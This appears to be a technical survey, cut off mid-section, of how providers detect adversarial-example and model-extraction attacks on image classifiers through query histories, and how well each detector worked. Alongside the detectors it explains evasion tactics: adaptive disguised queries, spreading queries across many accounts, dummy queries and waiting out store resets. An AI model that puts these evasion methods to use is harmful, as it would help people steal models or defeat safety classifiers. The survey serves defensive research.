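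Chen and colleagues used *m* = √10, so *m*² is 10. A copy at distance 1 from its original adds 1 to the loss. Two different images at distance 2 are too close and add 10 − 4 = 6, while two at distance 4 add nothing.

They set the threshold so that if someone sent the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of the images, or about 50 of 50,000. This false-positive rate is per query and applies to traffic made up of unrelated photographs. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

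A larger *k* allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, which forces the attacker to spread the queries farther apart. But the detector can't flag anything until it has stored *k* queries. The threshold rose steeply up to about *k* = 50 and then levelled off, so the detector uses *k* = 50. Averaging over this many neighbours also makes it less likely to flag occasional repeats. If a customer sends the same photograph twice, one of the 50 distances is zero, which lowers the mean by only about 2%.

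After each detection, the provider can clear the account's store. In the experiments, the attacks continued after each detection as if the attacker had opened a new account. The number of detections is therefore the number of accounts the attacker would lose. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time.

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51.0 |
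| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51.1 |

The last column shows that the detector flagged queries as often as it could. It needs 50 stored queries to compare against, so the 51st is the earliest it can flag, and it clears the store after each detection. NES triggered more detections (6,377) than the Boundary Attack because it sent 22 times as many queries, so the higher count doesn't mean that NES is easier to recognize.

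An attacker who needs fewer queries therefore loses fewer accounts, however well the detector works. Li, Shan and colleagues measured a median of 957 queries for HSJA on CIFAR-10, which would cause at most 18 detections. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that SurFree, another recent attack, needed an average of only 167 queries when any wrong label counted as success. An attacker using SurFree would lose about three accounts.

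Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers altered each query, for instance by changing its brightness or rotating it, to make the images look less alike without changing the model's answer. Most of these alterations made the attack less successful, and the detector still flagged about one query in 51. However, the test favoured the detector because its encoder had been trained on the same kinds of alteration.

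A neural network trained to produce the disguises worked better. With it, NES caused one detection per 138 queries, or 97 detections per successful attack. Measuring distances between raw pixels instead of using the encoder would have produced only 12 detections. A 2023 study evaded Stateful Detection with a stronger adaptive attack.

An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector could also avoid detection by clearing the store of earlier queries. If the provider deletes queries after 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections means waiting 9,700 hours, more than a year. If the store holds an account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images each time. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500 at Google's rates at the time.

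### Attacks prepared offline

Comparing queries doesn't help against an adversarial example that the attacker built on a surrogate model. The finished image has no near-duplicates among the stored queries unless someone has already sent the original photograph.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which the provider trains the target model on adversarial examples made with several other models. They tested the resulting classifier with adversarial images built on a different classifier. Images made with the single-step gradient method (FGSM) fooled an ordinary classifier 74% of the time and the adversarially trained one 14% of the time. For one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the rate fell from 59% to 16%. But the classifier's error rate on unaltered images, which honest customers would submit, rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

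An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In one test, the attacker sent 8,192 widely spaced variations of an image, trained a small surrogate model on the answers, and used it to build the adversarial example. The attack triggered 82 detections and succeeded 14% of the time, even though the attacker only needed the model to output its second most likely label. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing better queries could make such attacks harder to detect.

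Someone who doesn't care which image the model gets wrong doesn't need an attack. A classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one image in 13, so they can find an error by sending a handful of ordinary photographs.

### Blacklight's shared store of fingerprints

Stateful Detection compares a new query with every stored one, so the work grows with the store. This makes it expensive to keep a single store for all accounts, which is what a provider needs if attackers spread their queries over many accounts. Blacklight replaces the distance calculation with a table lookup. For a CIFAR-10 image, Li, Shan and colleagues use the following steps:

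1. Quantise the image by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels, 50 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
2. Write the image's 3,072 numbers in a single row and take every segment of 20 consecutive numbers. There are 3,053 of these overlapping segments.
3. Apply a hash function to each segment, together with a secret value called a salt. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number, and always gives the same number for the same input.
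4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. Look up each of the 50 hashes in a table of earlier fingerprints and count how many each earlier query shares. If any query shares more than 25, flag the new one.

If an attack changes one number in the image from 61 to 63, the fingerprint stays the same because both round to 50. A change from 74 to 76 would move the rounded value from 50 to 100 and give new hashes to the 20 or so segments that contain it. That is less than 1% of all segments, so the fingerprint would probably stay the same or lose one hash. Two images that share 90% of their segments will have about 45 of their 50 hashes in common, while two that share 10% will have about five.

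Blacklight sorts the hashes so that it keeps the same ones when two images match. If it picked 50 at random from each image, two identical images would have almost none in common. The salt prevents an attacker from working out which segments end up in the fingerprint.

Li, Shan and colleagues compared Blacklight with Stateful Detection on CIFAR-10. The provider refused every flagged query, but the attacker could continue from another account, up to 100,000 queries. The table includes ECO, an attack that uses confidence scores without estimating a gradient. Each cell lists the result for Stateful Detection first, then the result for Blacklight.

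| Attack | Attack queries flagged | Average queries to first flag | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with confidence scores | 1.8% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
| NES with labels only | 1.3% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% / 68.8% | 54 / 28 | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% / 99.6% | 53 / 2 | 78% / 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% / 96.4% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |

Stateful Detection's low figures are mostly a result of clearing the store after each flag, which means it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. Chen and colleagues designed it to ban an account at the first flag, and this test doesn't count the lost accounts. The comparison is still relevant when attackers can easily replace banned accounts, since refusing one query in 51 hardly slows an attack.

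Blacklight can flag the second query of an attack because it needs only one match, whereas Stateful Detection needs 50 neighbours. It detected every attack on all four image sets tested, with a false-positive rate below 0.1% per query. To test it against more efficient attacks, Li, Shan and colleagues kept only 10 evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected at least 91% of HSJA, ECO and score-based NES attacks, but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks.

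Blacklight searched 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the time stayed nearly constant as the store grew. Calculating pixel distances between one ImageNet photograph and a million others, by contrast, took 23 minutes. But each Blacklight fingerprint takes up 50 × 32 = 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes for a million queries, while an embedding of 256 two-byte numbers takes up 512 bytes.

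The provider also has to empty Blacklight's store from time to time. If it does this every day, an attacker can pause after each refusal and resume the next day. HSJA would then need an average of 1,092 days to succeed on CIFAR-10.

In later tests, Blacklight missed more attack queries. It flagged 21% of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10 in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues and 24% in tests by Park and colleagues. Both let the attack aim for any wrong label, whereas Li, Shan and colleagues had required a particular one. The two later studies differ widely on SurFree, with 7% of queries flagged in one and 99% in the other. One possible reason is that Park and colleagues recorded sequences of 100,000 queries, far more than SurFree usually needs, and queries may lie closer together late in an attack.

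### Linking queries into groups

Blacklight and PIHA, a 2023 detector that uses perceptual image hashing, both assess a query by its closest match alone. As Li, Zhang and colleagues describe it, PIHA blurs the image slightly, records local patterns of light and dark, and hashes them. Small changes to individual pixels affect these patterns less than they affect Blacklight's segments.

An attacker can evade a rule based on the closest match by keeping the similarity between every pair of queries below the threshold. Suppose a detector flags any query that shares more than half of its hashes with an earlier one. If an attacker sends 200 queries that each share 20% of their hashes with the most similar earlier query, the detector flags none of them. It would still flag a benign photograph that happens to share 60% of its hashes with an earlier one.

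Query Provenance Analysis adds up such weak links. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Their similarity is the share of hashes they have in common, usually calculated with PIHA's method. Linked queries form groups, and a group's score is the sum of its links' similarities. In the example, the attack's 199 links score 199 × 0.2 ≈ 40, while the honest pair scores 0.6.

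The detector then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the highest score in a set is an outlier. The test subtracts the mean from the highest score and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If the result is too large to be due to chance, the detector marks the group with that score as suspicious and repeats the test on the remaining groups.

Finally, a graph neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group of more than 15 queries. An attack typically sends many variations of one image, then steps to a new image and sends many variations of that, which produces a series of connected clusters. Benign queries connect less regularly. This stage is important because the average FPR against HSJA was 5.3% per query without it.

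Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on four image sets, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. The table gives their averages. The average for PIHA leaves out one image set because PIHA didn't work well on greyscale images.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | FPR per query | Queries before the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 0.77% | 5 |
| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 5 |
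| Query Provenance Analysis | 96% | 0.04% | 20 |

Query Provenance Analysis improves coverage over Blacklight mainly on the Boundary Attack and SurFree. It usually flagged more than 90% of these attacks' queries, while Blacklight flagged only 1% to 5% in some tests. The difference in FPR is less convincing because most of Blacklight's average comes from a single test on handwritten digits, where it flagged 13% of benign images. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight's FPR was about 0.05%, half that of Query Provenance Analysis.

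Waiting for a group to form also gives the attacker more time. Most attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries, so a delay of 20 is short, but Li, Zhang and colleagues note that some attacks finish within 10 queries on easy images.

Despite the extra analysis, the detector handled up to 7.7 times as many queries per second as Blacklight. It keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk, so it has fewer queries to compare. When four attacks ran at once, the detector flagged 97% of their queries if the attacks had the same target image and 94% if they had different ones.

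### Patterns in how the queries change

Park and colleagues compare the changes between successive queries instead of the queries themselves. If *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are successive queries, the changes are δ<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Their measure, delta similarity, is the cosine of the angle between these changes. It is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

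Attacks that estimate a gradient produce characteristic values of delta similarity. Such an attack adds different random noise to the same image each time, and random vectors with thousands of entries are almost exactly at right angles to one another. For example, if the noise in three successive queries is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the changes between queries are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of these changes and adding the products gives −1. Each change has length √2, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a delta similarity of −1/2. This is one of the values that Park and colleagues observed most often for HSJA.

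NES mostly gives a cosine of −0.71 because it tries each random shift and then its opposite. For example, with shifts of (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the changes between consecutive queries are (−2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and their cosine is −2/(2√2) ≈ −0.71. Benign photographs give widely scattered values.

The detector, GWAD (Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection), collects the last 256 values in a histogram. A small neural network then classifies the histogram as benign or as one of six known attacks. Park and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and checked it at 500 random points during each attack. It detected the attack at 99.4% or more of these points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it sometimes classified it as the wrong attack. It also detected two attacks that were not in its training data. This makes sense because the histogram depends on how an attack searches and very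 little on what the images show.

GWAD needs 258 queries to fill its histogram, and an attack such as SurFree may finish sooner. It also relies on the order of the queries, so unrelated images between the attack queries disrupt the pattern. Detection was still perfect with 1.5 benign queries for every attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and to almost zero with ten. An attacker can add such images deliberately, and a stream shared by many customers would contain them anyway.

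Park and colleagues therefore added a screening step that compares a rough outline of each image with those of the last 100 queries and passes on only images with similar outlines. The step raised the detection rate to over 99% when there were ten benign queries per attack query. But the combined detector again depends on similarity between images, which GWAD was meant to avoid.

Both GWAD and Query Provenance Analysis resisted the 2023 adaptive attack much better than Blacklight and PIHA did in their authors' tests.

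### Honest near-duplicates

A fixed camera can produce the same kind of traffic as an attack. Suppose a warehouse sends one frame per second to an image classifier to check whether a gate is open. Most frames differ only by a little sensor noise, much of which Blacklight's rounding removes. The frames then have nearly the same fingerprints, so Blacklight would flag almost all of them. Stateful Detection would do the same once it had stored 50 frames.

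The low FPRs reported for these detectors come mainly from tests on collections of unrelated photographs. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Query Provenance Analysis on videos of faces, and Park and colleagues tested GWAD on the other three sets in the table. All figures are FPRs per image.

| Benign images | Blacklight | PIHA | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from videos of faces | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% (Query Provenance Analysis) |
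| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0% (GWAD) |
| Night-time aerial images | 16.9% | Needs colour | 1.3% (GWAD) |
| Nearly identical film frames | 25.5% | 26.2% | 18.0% (GWAD) |

GWAD probably does badly on the film frames because noisy frames of a still scene, like the queries used to estimate a gradient, are each a fixed picture plus independent noise, which gives a delta similarity of about −1/2. Query Provenance Analysis did far better on the face videos, but changes in viewing angle split those frames into several scattered groups, so video from a fixed camera would be a harder test.

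*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tells these cases apart using the target model's soft labels, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each class. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to shift steadily during an attack. Noise in a camera picture doesn't depend on the model's answers, so the probability should only fluctuate.

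Their detector first collects similar queries into sequences, using hashed segments in much the same way as Blacklight but with additional randomness. When a sequence has at least 15 queries, it takes the class that the model predicted for the first one and lists that class's probability for every query. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the values in a series are related to the ones before them:

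*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σ<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>k</sub>² / (*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of queries and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the correlation between values *k* places apart. The test converts *Q* into a p-value, the chance of getting a *Q* at least that large if the values were unrelated. The detector flags the sequence if the p-value is below 0.025.

Suppose the probability of "dog" falls by the same amount with each of 15 queries. Testing only the correlation between neighbouring values (*r*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8) gives *Q* = 15 × 17 × 0.64/14 ≈ 11.7 and a p-value of about 0.0006, so the detector flags the sequence. If the probability just fluctuates and *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1, *Q* is 0.18 and the p-value is 0.67. With only six queries, even the steady fall would give a p-value of 0.12, which is why the detector waits for a longer sequence.

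Lee, Fang and Chang compared their detector with Blacklight on 100 sequences of each kind, each 50 queries long. They also adjusted Blacklight's settings to maximize its overall accuracy. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, adjusted | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
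| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Adjusting Blacklight removed its false positives but made it miss about half of the attacks, so similarity alone could not separate attacks from camera frames in this test. The soft labels separated them perfectly. When Lee, Fang and Chang instead mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera frames, an average of 6% of the queries their detector flagged on ImageNet were benign, compared with 42% for Blacklight's standard settings. They call this a false positive rate, but it is a share of flagged queries, so it isn't comparable with the FPRs given elsewhere. Their detector needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

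A threshold of 0.025 should flag about one sequence in 40 even when there is no pattern, and Lee, Fang and Chang measured 2% for sequences of randomly chosen images. At one frame per second, a detector that tested each separate block of 15 frames from the warehouse camera would raise a false alarm roughly every ten minutes. Fading daylight or a lorry slowly approaching the gate could also make the model's confidence rise or fall steadily, as it does in an attack. The 100 camera sequences produced no false alarms, but each would cover less than a minute at that frame rate.

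## Distances between queries as a sign of model extraction

A client copying a model gains little from near-duplicate queries, so a detector that checks only for near-duplicates can miss an extraction attack. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed detectors that instead check for unnatural spacing between a client's queries, or for queries that differ from the training data. The results are outdated because they come from small image classifiers. The objection that an attacker can send the same kind of queries as an honest customer still applies to current models.

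### How extraction queries are spread

An attacker who wants to copy a model has to learn how it behaves across all the inputs customers might send, whereas building an adversarial example requires learning where the boundary between two labels runs near one image. Two queries that are very close together will probably get the same label, so the second adds little information for training the copy.

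Suppose a model takes two numbers between 0 and 1 as input, and an attacker sends 100 queries in a 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 0.1. A detector that flags queries less than 0.05 apart will never flag this attacker. But the grid is easy to recognize, because every query is exactly 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. If the attacker chose the 100 points at random, these distances would vary widely around an average of about 0.05.

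An image has too many pixels for an attacker to query every combination of pixel values in a grid, so attackers extracting an image classifier take their queries from one of three sources.

| Source of the queries | How the attacker gets them | Possible sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Starts with a few real images and changes them repeatedly | Unusually regular distances |
| Synthetic images | Draws random pixels, or trains a network to generate images | Little resemblance to real photographs |
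| Natural images | Downloads photographs or uses a public collection | A different subject from the training data, or no sign at all |

### Distances that are too regular

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed *PRADA*, a detector for the first two sources. They expected the distances between an honest client's queries to follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, because the distances between random points in a bounded space do. But PRADA uses the distance from each query to its nearest neighbour, which this result doesn't cover, so the assumption rests mainly on their measurements.

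An attacker who alters images produces a different distribution of distances. In one common attack, the attacker starts with ten real images per class, trains a first copy of the model on the API's answers, and shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the copy's error. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so each new image lies about √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from its original. The attacker sends the new images, retrains the copy and repeats the process, doubling the number of images each time. Hundreds of queries then have almost the same distance to their nearest neighbour, which creates a spike in the distribution.

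PRADA checks each client separately:

1. Find the class that the target model predicts for the new query.
2. Measure the query's Euclidean distance to each of the client's stored queries with the same predicted class. Add the smallest distance to a list that covers all classes.
3. Store the query only if this smallest distance is above the class's filter value. After storing a query, reset the filter to the mean minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances of the stored queries, but never lower it.
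4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, leave out any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and calculate how well the rest fit a normal distribution.
5. Raise an alarm if the fit is below a threshold δ.

The filter saves memory. Suppose a client has four stored dog photographs, with smallest distances of 0, 6, 5 and 5 (the first query of a class counts as 0). Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.3, so the filter is 4 minus 2.3, or 1.7. If a new dog photograph is 1 away from the nearest stored one, PRADA adds the distance to the list but doesn't store the photograph. If it is 4 away, PRADA adds the distance and stores the photograph. In the experiments, PRADA stored between 1,800 and 3,400 images for honest clients who had sent 6,000.

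To measure the fit, PRADA uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

*W* = (Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>(i)</sub>)² / Σ<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)²

where *x*<sub>(i)</sub> are the distances in increasing order, *x̄* is their mean, and the *a*<sub>i</sub> are constants from a standard table. *W* is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others. Five values are enough to show the calculation, and their constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. If an honest client's distances are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the weighted sum is 0.665 × 4 + 0.241 × 2 = 3.14. Its square is 9.87 and the denominator is 10, so *W* is 0.99. An attacker might have one real image at a distance of 6 and four altered ones at a distance of 1. The weighted sum is then 0.665 × 5 = 3.32, the denominator is 20, and *W* is 0.55. With δ = 0.95, PRADA would flag only the attacker.

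Juuti and colleagues tested four attacks on classifiers for MNIST digits and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The doubling attack is described above. The random-target attack shifts images towards randomly chosen classes, using larger steps. The colour attack changes the colour channels of existing images. The line-search attack sends 5,000 images of random pixels, then points between them where the label changes. The table gives the number of queries each attacker could send before triggering the alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of 50-query windows from honest clients that contained at least one alarm.

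| Target model and δ | FPR per window | Line search | Doubling | Random target | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched from the starting images to artificial ones. The switch came after 100 queries for digits and 430 for traffic signs. PRADA didn't flag the 5,000 images of random pixels, because the distances between them are close to normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues even included clients who sent random pixels among their examples of honest traffic.

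PRADA's results on traffic signs depend heavily on its detection threshold, δ. PRADA missed the random-target attack at both lower thresholds because the attack's larger steps happened to produce distances like those between real traffic signs. It caught the attack when δ was raised to 0.94. The reported false-positive rate at that threshold was 0.1%, but this excludes honest clients such as a car that photographs each sign 30 times as it approaches, and these sequences caused many false alarms. Even without them, a client who sent 6,000 images, or 120 windows, would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

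Early detection doesn't necessarily protect the model either. With only the 100 real digits and their labels, the best training method produced a copy that reached 83% agreement with the target model, measured by average F1 score. After 102,400 queries, agreement reached 98%. An attacker whom PRADA stopped at query 130 would therefore already have a fairly good copy. For traffic signs, which are harder to classify, the 430 starting images gave only 32% agreement.

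An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. They calculated this from distances alone, and found it difficult to create actual images at the required distances. But PRADA analyzes each client's queries separately, so an attacker could avoid the need for dummy queries by spreading the useful ones over enough accounts.

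### Counting similar pairs

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) counts pairs of similar queries instead of testing the shape of a distribution. It converts each query to an embedding and counts two queries as a similar pair if their embeddings are close enough. If an account has too many similar pairs, the provider bans it. A customer who occasionally sends the same photograph twice would stay below the limit, but an attacker who sends thousands of variations of a few images would soon exceed it.

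Like Stateful Detection, SEAT measures similarity with an encoder, but it uses adversarial training. It searches for small changes that move an image's embedding as far as possible, then trains the encoder to keep the altered image close to the original. This prepares the encoder for an attacker who deliberately alters images so that their embeddings are far apart, which training on random rotations and changes in brightness doesn't do.

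Zhao and colleagues summarize SEAT's premise as being that extraction queries differ from benign ones in how similar they are to one another. This premise holds best for altered images. A set of unrelated photographs contains few similar pairs, whether an attacker or a customer sends it.

### Comparing a client with the training data

Another approach is to check whether a client's queries resemble the inputs the provider built the model for. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) do this with a detector called VarDetect. It uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a short code. The space of possible codes is called the latent space.

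Pal and colleagues trained the autoencoder to map the target model's training images to one region of this space, where each of the 32 numbers in the code is around 0. They also mixed the training images with random noise and trained the autoencoder to map these noisy images to another region, where the numbers are around 5. They used no examples of attacks. When they later encoded attack queries, the codes lay closer to those of the noisy images.

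VarDetect keeps each client's last 100 queries and compares their codes with those of the training images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of codes *A* and *B*,

MMD² = mean *K*(*a*, *a′*) + mean *K*(*b*, *b′*) − 2 · mean *K*(*a*, *b*), with *K*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2σ²)

The first two terms measure how similar the codes within each set are, and the last measures how similar the two sets are. VarDetect sums *K* over five values of σ, but this example uses only σ = 1. Suppose each code is a single number and the training images have codes 0 and 1. A client whose queries have the same two codes gets an MMD of 0. If the queries instead have codes 1 and 2, the within-set means are both 0.80 and the between-set mean is 0.59, so the MMD is √(0.80 + 0.80 − 1.17) ≈ 0.66. For codes 5 and 6, the between-set mean is almost 0 and the MMD is 1.27.

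Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against 12 attacks on classifiers for clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs and house numbers. The attacks used altered images, synthetic images, or ImageNet photographs unrelated to the target model's task. They also simulated two types of honest client, one sending test images from the training classes and the other sending images from related classes that the target model had never seen, such as other traffic signs. In the main comparison, a threshold of 0.5 separated all three types of attack from both types of honest client on all three datasets. At 0.25, VarDetect also flagged the clients with unseen classes on two datasets, and at 1.0 it missed the ImageNet attack on two. The paper reports only whether each simulated client triggered an alarm, so it gives no false-positive rate across many honest accounts.

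The next table shows the accuracy of the copies that attackers obtained. In each cell, the first number is for an attacker who had 100,000 queries and faced no detector, and the second is for one whom VarDetect blocked at the first alarm.

| Target model's images | Altered images | Random pixels | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 85% / 76% | 25% / 8% | 81% / 12% |
| Traffic signs | 90% / 54% | 69% / 5% | 94% / 7% |
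| House numbers | 71% / 41% | 51% / 15% | 93% / 16% |

Without a detector, training a copy on unrelated photographs was the most effective attack on two of the three models. Blocking made these copies nearly useless, but it did much less against attackers who started with a few images of the right kind. As with PRADA, the first real images provided much of the copy's accuracy. Pal and colleagues give the threshold for this experiment as 0.25, though one table caption says 0.5. If it was 0.25, some of the protection came from a setting that also blocked honest clients with unfamiliar images.

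VarDetect can also miss an attack that a client hides among ordinary queries. At a threshold of 0.25, it generally detected clients when 15% of their queries were malicious, but it missed all three attacks in the clothing test when only 5% were.

### Distances inside the target model

*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison using the target model's own activations. For each class, the provider picks as anchors 20 or 100 training images that the model classifies with high confidence. For each query, FDINet measures the Euclidean distance at five layers between the query's activations and those of every anchor for the predicted class. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances, together called the feature distortion index (FDI).

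In the earlier toy classifier, two anchors for "cat" might have activations (0.2, 3.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 3.3, 0.3). A photograph of an ordinary cat with activations (0.3, 3.4, 0.3) is 0.14 from each anchor. A photograph of a house number that the model labels "cat" might have activations (0.1, 1.2, 0.1), which are 2.31 and 2.13 from the anchors.

A small neural network then classifies the list of distances as benign or malicious. Yao and colleagues trained it on distances calculated for the training images and for a second set of images, which stood in for attack queries. FDINet judges a client by the share of queries in a window that the network marks as malicious. It has to store these decisions but not the queries.

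Averaging over a window of queries is essential because the network often misclassifies single queries. It marked up to 35% of honest queries as malicious on CIFAR-10 and up to 44% on traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 alarm threshold was 0.47 for a window of 50 queries. If each honest query had an independent 35% chance of being marked, about 4% of these windows would exceed the threshold, and almost no window of 500 would. The measured false-positive rates were similar: 2% to 4% for windows of 50 and zero for windows of 500.

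Yao and colleagues also ran their own versions of PRADA and SEAT against the same six attacks. The target models classified CIFAR-10 images, traffic signs, faces and photographs of skin lesions. The table gives the range of results across the four models for windows of 500 queries.

| Detector | Attacks with altered images flagged | Attacks with generated images flagged | Attacks with natural images flagged | Honest windows flagged |
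|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 97–100% | 1–34% | 0–39% | 1–36% |
| SEAT | 69–91% | 75–90% | 0–65% | 0–4% |
| FDINet | 87–96% | 100% | 80–100% | 0% |

PRADA was the best detector for altered images, which its authors designed it to catch. But on CIFAR-10 it flagged honest windows more often (36%) than windows from one attack that used natural images (28%). Yao and colleagues also report that PRADA detected nothing in windows of 50 queries, which was inevitable because it waits for more than 100. Researchers have since tested PRADA and SEAT on text too.

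FDINet can also compare pairs of clients to find attackers who split their queries among several accounts. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between two suspicious clients' distances, FDINet classifies them as working together. These classifications were correct for more than 91% of pairs in a simulation with 100 clients, but each client had sent 50,000 queries, and an attacker with many accounts would normally send far fewer from each. The test was also poor at separating two different attacks that drew their images from the same collection, so its results may partly reflect the source of the images.

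### Attackers who send natural images

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to detect attackers who have only a few real images, and explicitly set aside those with large collections, although attacks using large collections already existed. Aalto University's *EDSMLS presentation* (2019) explains that an attacker using one such method, Knockoff Nets, needs no knowledge of the training data and queries the target model with natural images, which may come from a different distribution. If the attacker picks photographs at random from a large collection, the distances between them should not look artificial. Detectors that compare a client's queries only with one another therefore have little evidence of an attack, which is consistent with the low detection rates for PRADA and SEAT on natural images.

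One reply is that most attackers don't have images of the right kind, so their queries will differ from the training data even if the spacing looks normal. VarDetect's results on ImageNet photographs and FDINet's high detection rates support this. However, FDINet's test was easier than a real deployment in two ways. First, for three of the four target models, the attackers' natural images came from the second collection used to train the detector. The individual images didn't overlap, but FDINet may have learned to recognize those collections. Second, the honest queries came from the same dataset as the target model's training images, whereas real customers have their own cameras and subjects.

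The face classifier is the exception to the first problem, because the detector's training images and the attackers' images came from different collections. FDINet still flagged 93% of the attack windows. But the attackers' queries were ordinary photographs of faces that differed from the training data because they came from a different collection. An honest customer's photographs would differ in the same way, and Yao and colleagues did not test whether FDINet would flag them. Pal and colleagues came closer by including clients with unseen classes, but even those clients' images came from the same datasets as the training images.

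*SAME* (2023) keeps no record of earlier queries. It hides part of each image and uses an autoencoder, trained on the target model's training images, to reconstruct the whole. It faces the same difficulty, because an honest customer's unusual photograph could be as hard to reconstruct as an attacker's.

An attacker can also make natural images look more typical. Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who had some of the target model's training images and a public pre-trained network, and who altered each query so that its activations in that network resembled those of a training image. FDINet's detection rate for natural-image attacks on CIFAR-10 was at least 80% without this alteration, even with windows of only 50 queries, but fell to between 32% and 64% with it.

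If an attacker has plenty of images of the right kind, VarDetect lets the queries through by design, because it treats such images as benign. This attacker arguably has less to gain. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, note that extraction research commonly presumes that attackers save on both collecting and labelling data. Someone who already has the images saves only on labels. That saving can still be large, for instance if the alternative is to pay dermatologists to label images of skin lesions.

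A provider could try to measure directly how much a client has learned about its model. An earlier detector, the Extraction Monitor, trains a local copy of the model on each client's queries and warns the provider when the copy becomes accurate. When Yao and colleagues tested it, the monitor gave honest clients high scores because their queries were also good training data. It gave low scores to two attacks that used generated images, even though one of them produced accurate copies.

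## Comparing language-model traffic with normal traffic

A provider can test whether a window of traffic differs from normal traffic. In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong reported that a simple test of this kind detected most extraction attacks on language models with few false alarms. In an October benchmark with Liu as first author, the test missed an attack whose queries were mostly real users' prompts. Other recent detectors compare queries across accounts to find harmful requests that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts.

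### Why a single text query reveals little

Someone copying a language model can use almost any text as a query. The attacks in the June study used Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, all of which honest customers also send.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested two existing methods of detecting individual extraction queries. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.70. DATE, a neural network that learns what normal text looks like, had an AUROC of 0.495, which is no better than guessing. Both had done much better in their original tests, which used text on unfamiliar topics.

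A weak signal can still add up over many queries. Suppose 10% of a provider's normal queries are about medicine. One medical question is no evidence of an attack, but a window of 1,500 normal queries should contain about 150 medical questions, and 400 would be almost impossible by chance.

The window can contain queries from one account, a group of accounts or all customers, though pooling accounts mixes an attacker's queries with normal traffic.

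### Maximum mean discrepancy on sentence embeddings
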